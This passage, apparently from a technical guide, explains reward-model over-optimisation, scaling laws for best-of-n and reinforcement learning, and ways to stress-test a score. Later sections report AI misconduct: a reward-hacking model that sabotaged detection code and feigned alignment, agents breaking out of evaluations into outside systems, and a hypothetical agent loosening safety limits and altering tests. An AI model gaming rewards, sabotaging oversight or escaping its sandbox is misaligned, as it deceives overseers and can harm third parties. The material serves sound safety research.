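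For best-of-n, the gain peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero. This is at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, reached with about 148 drafts. The gain is 0.64 with 4 drafts, 1.00 with 148 and 0.81 with 10,000. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β*d*.

The best-of-n formula also predicted new results well. The researchers had chosen it using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats.

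A purely regressional effect with normal errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure, in which optimisation moves the answers away from those in the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the value, since they found light tails in the models they examined. Alternatively, they say, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

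Bigger proxy models gave better gold scores and smaller losses from over-optimisation. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. The larger of the two models used to write answers started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one's.

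Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same point on these curves, both as the gold score rose and as it fell. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot. A developer who finds that best-of-n peaks at 4 nats therefore can't conclude that reinforcement learning should stop at 4 nats. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

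The same rise and fall appears with *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first fitting a reward model to them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. With loose limits on KL, quality peaked after only a quarter of the training data and then declined.

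Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with a method called IPO. Among models of the same size, accuracy at predicting the preferences in the data had almost no relationship to the quality of the summaries, so a developer who watched only that accuracy could miss the peak in win rate.

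### How data limits the useful budget

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, there is a large universe of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability *p*. The developer has *M* comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or which responses a future prompt will admit. The optimised policy may use those comparisons in any way, but its KL divergence from the base policy can't exceed a budget *K*. Its average gain over the base policy, Δ, then satisfies

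Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the ceiling, so more data doesn't raise it when the KL budget is the constraint, and vice versa.

The proof handles the two limits separately, starting with the KL budget. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so the rewards it obtains are normal with mean μ. (If a prompt admits no response, the model supplies a fallback worth μ.) A standard inequality bounds how far the average of any quantity can move when the probabilities change by a KL of *K*. For every *t* > 0, it gives Δ ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2. Setting *t* = √(2*K*)/σ minimises the right-hand side and gives Δ ≤ σ√(2*K*).

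The data limit how much the policy can gain. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, and a prompt admits at most 2*pM* of those on average. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than always choosing the best of about 2*pM* responses. The highest of *N* normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean. The 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of gaining nothing.

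Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get close to this ceiling by taking about √(2*M*) responses, comparing every pair and choosing among the ones a prompt admits. When *K* and the relevant data are both large, this procedure gains at least about σ√(2 min{*K*, log(*p*√(2*M*))}), which is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The same holds for noisy labels if the noise follows the usual model, in which errors are most likely when two responses are close in quality. They conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(*pM*).

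Suppose *p* = 0.5 and the number of comparisons, *M*, rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. The data term, log(1 + 2*pM*), rises from 6.4 to 12.6 nats, so the usable budget roughly doubles. The ceiling on the gain rises by only about 40%, from 3.6σ to 5.0σ. In best-of-n, the usable number of drafts also rises roughly 500-fold, from about 1,600 to about 800,000. No developer knows *p*, so the absolute figures mean little, but once 2*pM* is large, ten times as much data adds about 2.3 nats to the data term whatever *p* is.

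The formula gives an upper bound on the true reward, and that bound never falls as optimisation increases. It gives the point beyond which extra optimisation can't help, but it doesn't predict when optimisation starts to do harm. In the proof's construction, the proxy is each response's expected reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. A trained reward model falls short of that ideal, so the true reward can peak earlier and then decline.

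To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts and keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest average gold gain that any *n* up to 8,192 could reach. They then fitted four curves of the form *a* + *bf*(*M*), each to ten trained models. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the share of variation that each curve explained was:

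| *f*(*M*) | *R*² |
|---|---|
| √log *M* | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

The returns to data clearly diminish fast, but for this proxy the results don't show whether √log *M* or log *M* fits better. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, log *M* fitted very slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log *M* fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. The pattern also held when they replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which reweights existing responses instead of training a model.

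These fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so the advice on how to set the budget still rests mainly on the theory. The gold scores weren't normal for the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, which makes the good fit more impressive but leaves open why the law works. They say that human preferences and actual policy training still need to be tested.

### What a synthetic gold model can't show

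Gao and colleagues' paper shows which answers the proxy picked at each *n* for one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct and which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 drafts, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so this counts as a recovery on the curve.

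The experiments measure the gap between a proxy and a gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues describe as their main limitation. Human labels have a similar gap, since labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes, because both are language models trained to score text. If they do, the gold score will keep rising when a person's ratings would fall, and the measured peak will come after the real one.

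Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to deliberately manipulate a score, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Their systems wrote single answers to prompts, so the experiments don't cover an agent that can tamper with its own scoring. Every curve is an average over prompts, so a rare but severe failure might barely move it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Developers of general-purpose AI can't write down the true goal, so they can't know the tail of the discrepancy between goal and proxy. The paper considers strong Goodhart failure a plausible default for such systems and calls for a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle.

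Their point about the true goal is sound, and no experiment with a synthetic gold model answers it. But measurement is still useful. Gao and colleagues predicted the curve from 6 to 10 nats before they measured it, although they were predicting the gold model's scores, not human judgements. The claim about the default relies on results for particular distributions, and the little direct evidence on reward models' tails suggests that they are light. A measured curve can show that a proxy fails within the range tested, but not that it is reliable beyond that range or for an objective that the gold measure misses.

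### How to measure your own curve

The office should begin with reports that played no part in building the score, and with the model and prompt named in its scope statement. For each report, it generates a large pool of drafts and ranks them by proxy score. It can use the same pool for every value of *n* by calculating how often each draft would have the highest score in a random group of size *n*. If the pool has *N* drafts, the one ranked *i*th from the bottom has the highest score in a fraction C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1)/C(*N*, *n*) of the groups, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used an estimator of this kind, which gives much steadier results than drawing groups at random.

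Suppose a pool has only four drafts and the experts' marks, from the highest proxy score to the lowest, are 60, 90, 70 and 40. There are six possible pairs. The top-scoring draft wins three of them, the next wins two and the third wins one, so the expected mark for best-of-2 is (3 × 60 + 2 × 90 + 1 × 70)/6, or 71.7. The full set of results is:

| *n* | Expected expert mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 |
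| 2 | 71.7 |
| 3 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 60.0 |

For this report, the best of two drafts by proxy score is better than a random draft, but the best of four is worse than a random draft. A single report is weak evidence, so the office averages the curves over all its reports.

Experts don't have to mark every draft. In a pool of 1,000 drafts, the 40 with the highest scores account for over 98% of the winners when *n* = 100. The office can have experts mark all 40 and a random sample of the rest, weighting each sampled mark by the number of drafts it represents.

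The office then plots the average gains in the experts' marks and the proxy score against √KL on the same chart. It divides each gain by that measure's standard deviation across the base policy's drafts to make the two comparable. The warning sign is a fall in the line for the experts' marks, since a steady gap between the lines could be only a regressional effect.

The number of reports matters more than the number of drafts, because the curve is often nearly flat around its peak. In the earlier example, the gain fell by 0.19 between 148 drafts and 10,000. If the difference between those two points has a standard deviation of 1 across reports, 100 reports give a standard error of 0.1, and the office could easily miss the fall; 400 reports reduce the standard error to 0.05. The confidence intervals should come from resampling whole reports, not single drafts.

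The test should also go well beyond the intended use. An office that plans to choose among four drafts could test up to 100, to learn whether four is near a peak or far below one. It can fit Gao and colleagues' formula to the lower half of the range and record a prediction for the upper half before the experts mark those drafts. If the prediction fails, the office shouldn't trust the formula beyond 100 drafts either. If the gold line is still rising at 100, the office can conclude only that optimising the score worked up to 3.6 nats on these reports.

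Best-of-n can't replace a training run for testing the agent, because KL divergence from the starting model grows so differently under the two methods. The developer needs to save copies of the agent throughout training, run each on tasks kept out of training, and have people check what it did. Plotting those results against the proxy score, KL and the number of updates shows whether higher reward still goes with better work. Changing the reward model, the base model or the training method means measuring the curves again.

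## How good benchmark results can hide a severe failure

Even a carefully measured curve can miss a failure that is rare among ordinary drafts. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a fabricated finding, which gives it a true value of −10, and the reward model scores it above all the others. The remaining drafts follow the earlier example, in which true value and error are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1.

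If one draft in 1,000 is flawed and experts mark 500 at random, there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that they see no flawed ones. Even if they see one, the usual statistics may hardly change. Kendall's tau among the normal drafts is 0.5, and one flawed draft lowers it only to about 0.494, because that draft appears in just 499 of the 124,750 pairs.

Best-of-n, however, picks a flawed draft whenever there is one. With 100 drafts, the chance that none is flawed is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.905, and the winner's true value then averages 1.77. If any draft is flawed, the winner's true value is −10. The expected value is therefore 0.905 × 1.77 − 0.095 × 10, or 0.65.

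| Drafts | Chance that at least one is flawed | Winner's average true value if none is flawed | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −5.5 |

The expected value peaks at about 1.11 with around 26 drafts. Beyond about 175 drafts, the office would do better to pick one at random. The winning draft's score keeps rising throughout, and at *n* = 100 most winners are still excellent. If experts read ten of the winners at *n* = 100, there is a 37% chance that they see nothing wrong.

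Reading the highest-scoring drafts from large pools finds flaws much more efficiently than reading random drafts. Experts who read only the highest-scoring draft from each of five pools of 1,000 would have a 99.3% chance of finding a flawed one, while they would have to read about 3,000 random drafts for a 95% chance. But this works only if the base policy produces the flaw often enough for it to appear in a pool.

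A rarer and worse flaw might affect one draft in 100,000 and give that draft a true value of −1,000. It would lower the average true value of best-of-4 by about 0.04, the same as the original flaw, but a random test set of 500 would miss it 99.5% of the time.

An agent trained on the score would also encounter the original flaw. The agent in the second scope statement makes up to 320,000 attempts, so a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would occur about 320 times even at a constant rate. If it earned the highest score each time, training would probably make it more common.

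### What a low test error guarantees

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on a test set. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a low average error guarantees about a policy that maximises the model's score. The paper measures the loss as *regret*, the true value that a policy gives up compared with the best one, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

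The paper's first result is that a low enough test error guarantees that regret stays below any limit the developer chooses, as long as the test data give every possible action in every situation some probability, however small.

Suppose that, for a single prompt, the policy picks answer *a* although answer *b* is truly better. The reward model must have scored *a* at least as high as *b*, so its errors on the two answers must add up to at least the true gap between the answers. If every answer makes up at least a share *d* of the data, those two errors add at least *d* times the gap to the average error. So if the average error is ε, the gap is at most ε/*d*.

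Fluri and colleagues' general version covers sequences of decisions. It guarantees a regret below *L* if

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range *J* / range *R*) × min *D* × *L*.

Here ε is the average error as a share of the range of possible rewards, and min *D* is the probability of the rarest action in the data. Range *R* is the gap between the highest and lowest reward for one action, and range *J* is the gap in total reward between the best and worst policies. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

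The formula is hard to satisfy because of min *D*, the share of the data made up by the rarest kind of answer. If that share is a millionth and the developer will accept a regret of 0.1, then even in the most favourable case the formula requires an average error below about one part in 14 million of the reward range. Fluri and colleagues show that no formula of this kind could relax this requirement by more than a factor of √2.

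Their second result starts from a fixed error, which is closer to a developer's situation. If everything a bad policy does makes up less than a fraction ε of the data, a reward model with an error of ε can lead to that policy. For example, suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1, and the reward model is right about everything except one kind of answer, which makes up 0.1% of the test data. The true reward for those answers is 0, but the model gives them 1.01. Its average error is only about 0.001, yet a policy that maximises its score gives only those answers.

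A summary of the paper by Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot. Its developer trains a reward model to penalise helpful answers to dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. But a harmful answer can take many forms, including different languages or text with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain very few emoji answers, so the reward model could score them highly with almost no effect on its test error, and the chatbot could then learn to give them.

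More varied data can't always fix this. If the permitted error is 1% and there are 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, they can't each make up more than 1% of the data, so the same mistake is still possible for at least one of them. Fluri and colleagues prove that in such cases no data distribution is safe by their definition.

A KL penalty doesn't rule out a severe failure. Always giving an answer that the base policy gives once in a million attempts has a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If the penalty is 0.1 per nat, the reward model has to overrate that answer by only about 1.4 to offset it. When the reward model learns from preferences, this mistake adds very little to its test error, because the answer is rare and the gap between a predicted and an actual preference can't exceed 1, however inflated the reward is. Fluri and colleagues prove that large regret remains possible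 under a KL penalty if every prompt has a bad answer that the base policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Their positive result for regularised training guarantees only that the new policy will be better than the base policy.

These are worst-case results. A data distribution counts as unsafe if even one low-error reward model would lead to high regret, whether or not training would ever produce it. Lukas Fluri acknowledges in a summary that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. Fluri offers the theorems as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse, but calls them only weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. The theorems also assume that training finds the policy with the highest possible score (after any penalty), and real training usually stops well short of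 that.

### Whether training finds a rare flaw

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens before training reaches that point, using a simplified version of *policy gradient* training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest case, training pushes each output up or down in proportion to its current probability multiplied by its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. A very rare output therefore gets only a tiny push, even if its reward is much too high.

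If the proxy and the true reward differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on either one provably produces nearly the same policy for a limited time. This is a counterweight to Fluri and colleagues' results. If the agent's flaw occurred once in a billion attempts, it would almost certainly not appear in a run of 320,000 attempts.

The guarantee doesn't last long, however, because the starting probability it permits shrinks exponentially as training goes on. Suppose the reward error is as large as the model allows and the two policies may differ by at most 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs). Making the flaw a million times rarer, one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, extends the guarantee only about fourfold. Training may take much longer to find the flaw, but the theorem doesn't guarantee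 that delay.

A rare output can become more common during optimisation. In Shang and colleagues' model, rewarding one output also raises the probability of others with similar features. An agent that earns a higher score by slightly overstating its results might become more likely to invent them, even if it almost never did so at first.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Researchers have also tested empirically whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful it is. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

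The best reward model overall was right on 96.7% of the 450 safety prompts, so it preferred a worse answer on about 15. Each of these errors lowers the score by the same amount, whether the preferred answer was slightly unsuitable or dangerous.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to choosing a reward model for best-of-16. But best-of-16 applies only about 1.8 nats of optimisation. In the example with the fabricated finding, the flaw lowers the best-of-16 result by just 0.18, which would be easy to overlook when comparing averages.

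The benchmark was much worse at predicting results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common policy gradient method. Very low benchmark scores went with worse results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, as long as they suited the model being trained. Reward models built from a different line of models did considerably worse, including some with top benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary for training but not sufficient.

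They also reported results for the best version of each language model saved during training. That is a fair way to compare what reward models can achieve, but it would hide any decline after the peak. A developer who can't run the same tests on every saved version wouldn't know when to stop training.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference between using a reward model for best-of-n and using it for policy gradient training. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, but policy gradient training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a language model gives a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them at 0.9 and 0.1, and another at 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, so they work equally well for best-of-n. But the variance of the rewards is 0.16 for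 the first and 0.0001 for the second, so the second provides a very weak training signal.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. In the example, the second reward model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so its lower bound is about 12 times higher. Variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one language model can be a poor choice for another.

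They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model as the gold measure. Some of the proxies learned from comparisons between the language model's own answers and others from comparisons between other systems' answers. Razin and colleagues also made a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance by squeezing the gold rewards closer together without changing their order. After they put all the rewards on the same scale, four of the reward functions compared as follows:

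| Reward function | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on other systems' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from other systems' answers | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold measure | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate proxy with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first few passes through the data, training on a learned proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned proxies and could fall because of reward hacking. Razin and colleagues therefore don't claim that accuracy is unimportant. They also deliberately included an accurate proxy that they expected to do badly,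 so the negative correlations they found between accuracy and improvement are weak evidence about reward models in general.

The last column of the table shows how benchmarks can mislead. The proxy in the second row does better than the one in the first row when a developer tests it on other systems' answers, but worse on the answers it would score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the second one worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

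Errors in a proxy reward can even help training. In one of Shang and colleagues' examples, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. If the language model starts out giving the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training on the true reward makes the mediocre answer almost certain, then stalls because the model hardly ever produces any other answer. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 avoids this delay.

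They saw something similar when they trained a language model to follow two formatting rules. If one rule was much easier for the model, giving half marks for following a single rule could lead it to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both. When the two rules were about equally easy at the start, either scheme tended to work.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to devise versions of ranking accuracy that ignore errors unlikely to do harm. These versions were usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which of 13 reward models would improve a language model most. Still, their correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

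A reward model's accuracy is reasonable evidence that it can choose well among a few drafts, but weak evidence that it will work well for training. But most of these experiments measure average results, so a reward model could do well in all of them and still train a policy that occasionally fails disastrously.

### When a failure is severe and when it is only wasteful

If the flawed drafts in the first example were worth 0, the same as an average normal draft, best-of-1,000 would still gain 0.84. With an unlimited number of drafts, the gain would fall to 0, but the office would be no worse off than when it started. Optimisation does harm in the example because a flawed draft is assumed to be worth −10. Two theoretical papers try to explain why maximising a proxy might lead to an outcome much worse than the starting point.

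*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's objective. The features compete for limited resources. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which is harder and more expensive to measure. It leaves out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement, and well-being, which is the hardest to measure.

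Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, and none of the four can fall below 0. The true value is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, all four features reach 5 and the true value rises to 20. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The true value is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

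In this version the loss is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give exact conditions under which the loss has no such limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or very undesirable. Optimising any incomplete proxy then pushes true value below any given level, provided some feature outside the proxy can fall far enough.

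How bad the failure gets therefore depends on what the system can affect. Software that can only choose between four finished summaries can't take resources from anything else. The model also assumes that the robot optimises until the proxy can't rise any further, and that nobody changes the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions can produce much better results.

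Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely. In their setting, the designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy and the true reward are *consequentialist*, meaning that they depend only on the outcome, regardless of how the agent brings it about. The true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1.

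One definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably just fall over. *V*₀ is the best expected true reward that such a policy can achieve.

The second kind is an agent that understands the environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward function. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected true reward from an arbitrary function is *V̄*, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold *V*†, which lies between *V̄* + σ̄/2 and *V*₀. Catastrophe in their sense therefore means doing substantially worse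 than a harmless, useless system could, which is not necessarily the worst possible outcome.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information that the proxy must contain about the true reward to avoid catastrophe:

*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × *d*(*V*†, *V̄* + σ̄/2).

*I* is the number of bits, and *p* is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. *d* is the KL divergence between two coins with biases *a* and *b*, *d*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), with logarithms to base 2.

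To see where the 1/*p* comes from, suppose that all conceivable outcomes are divided at random among a billion lists, and only the outcomes on one list will turn out to be possible. The designer doesn't know which one. The agent will pick the outcome on that list with the highest proxy reward, so the proxy needs to put a good outcome at the top of most of the lists. The designer has to supply some information for each list, and information about one list doesn't help with another.

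Suppose *V*† is 0.5 and *V̄* + σ̄/2 is 0.001. Then *d* is about 4 bits, and if *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit about their preferences, so a proxy built from comparisons alone would need billions of them. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, far less than the text developers use to train a large language model, though only some of that text reveals anything about human preferences.

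Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures. In their example of an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They say that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of them. However, *d* depends on how hard it is to identify any safe outcome, which takes much less information than fully describing a particular one. If one outcome in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 1,000 bits. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. That may be possible if nearly all conceivable records are gibberish, but the estimate then depends heavily on how we count gibberish.

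The theorem's strongest assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so knowing whether one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether any other is. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and rewards are independent across cells. This makes *p* the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that *p* would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

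This seems doubtful for broad categories. An agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact set of log files, but a very good chance of producing some set in which the software runs normally. If a capable agent could reach that cell 90% of the time, the minimum in the example would fall from 4 billion bits to fewer than 5. This wouldn't prove the agent safe, since the theorem gives only a necessary amount of information, but the theorem would no longer be a reason to expect catastrophe. The main question is therefore how well a proxy generalises from the cases its designer considered to the ones an agent reaches. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

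The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are unrelated to what is attainable. But people want many things partly because they know those things are possible, and ordinary life continuing much as before is both attainable and fairly good. A designer who could use that connection might need much less information.

The theorem also does not establish that arbitrary optimisation would be disastrous. It assumes the gap between *V̄* and *V*₀, though the robot example makes the gap plausible for an agent with enough power over the world. For a weaker system, the gap may not exist. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting capability by the right amount can make even a poor proxy useful. They leave open whether the results apply to a system that developers train for a limited time and then stop updating, which they describe as the usual practice.

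They write that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can usually fix the problem by changing the objective. But they worry that a highly capable agent could fail in more ways than anyone could list in advance. One of their hypothetical examples is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy measures the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulation tests. Since most power cuts happen when safety sensors shut equipment down, the agent loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

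A developer could repair that proxy after seeing what the agent did. But fixing problems as they appear works only if somebody notices the first failure and can undo the damage. Most of the benign cases met both conditions, so they don't show what happens when either is missing.

### Reward hacking that spreads

A failure can also become more serious without the extreme optimisation that these theorems assume. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat on.

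The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

Anthropic's researchers then gave the model standard safety training with prompts like those in ordinary chats. It then behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. A developer who relied on the chat tests would have thought the problem solved. Running more of them wouldn't have revealed the failure, because it was common in a kind of task those tests left out.

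The study doesn't show how often this happens in normal development, since the researchers taught the model about cheating and selected tasks that allowed it. They also found that the wider misconduct largely disappeared when they told the model in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, even though it still cheated. So reward hacking doesn't inevitably lead to wider misconduct, and whether it does may depend on how the training presents the cheating. But developers can't judge how serious a reward hack is only by the damage it does to the task at hand, because a cheat that merely makes a test pass may be harmless in itself and still change how the model behaves elsewhere.

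A reward hack could also harm people who have nothing to do with the task. For example, an agent with internet access might break into another organisation's computers to find out how its own output is scored. This should be impossible under the second scope statement, because the agent can't reach the internet or the scoring program, but the developer should test that claim before training begins.

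## Trying to break the metric before relying on it

To test that claim, the developer could give a capable agent the same tools and permissions and tell it to try to reach the scoring program. Agents have escaped from evaluations before. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI was evaluating agents with reduced safeguards, and the agents compromised research infrastructure and then broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI named reward gaming as a contributing factor.

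The quality score needs the same treatment, because training will push the agent towards whatever scores well. If the score gives top marks to a report of work the agent never did, it is much better to find out in a trial than after 20,000 updates. NIST, the US standards agency, adds that models under evaluation may have learned to exploit graders during their own training, which is another reason to look for loopholes.

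Some stress tests look for flaws in a score, while others measure how often a particular system exploits a known flaw. A score can have a serious flaw that the current agent rarely exploits. This may be tolerable if the developer only wants to evaluate that agent, but not if the developer plans to train on the score.

### Optimising hard in isolation

The most direct test is to train against the metric as the developer plans to, but for longer and in a place where it can't cause harm. The developer could train a copy of the agent for 40,000 updates and have people check its work throughout. The setup is the same as for plotting the gold measure against the proxy, but here the reviewers look for bad work with a good score. They read the highest-scoring attempts and any that came just after a sudden jump in reward. Repeating the run several times helps, because the exploits the agent finds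 depend partly on chance.

This test can find exploits that nobody thought of. It misses exploits that don't occur in any of the runs, and those that reviewers mistake for good results.

The developer can also tell an agent to cheat, so that finding an exploit depends less on luck. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) suggests giving such an agent a budget, for example $10,000, and treating the environment as effectively secure if the agent hasn't compromised it after spending that much. The paper cautions that this is not a guarantee, and that the test is most informative when an agent can solve the tasks honestly for less than the budget. A developer would have to scale the budget to the planned use, because a million-dollar training run searches far more than a $10,000 trial. The developer should also check that the agent really tried to cheat,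 since a model that refuses would make any environment look secure.

The test environment has to be properly isolated. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a model in one of its cybersecurity evaluations ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that a test environment for such agents must be more secure than the target inside it, or the environment will be easier to break than the target.

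### Tasks with no honest solution

If a task can't be passed honestly, any pass reveals a problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. A language model altered the tests to contradict the task description. Some tasks have one wrong expected value, such as 3 where the right answer is 2, and others have two tests that require different results for the same input.

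The researchers kept the 349 SWE-bench tasks where both the original correct fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. They told the agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

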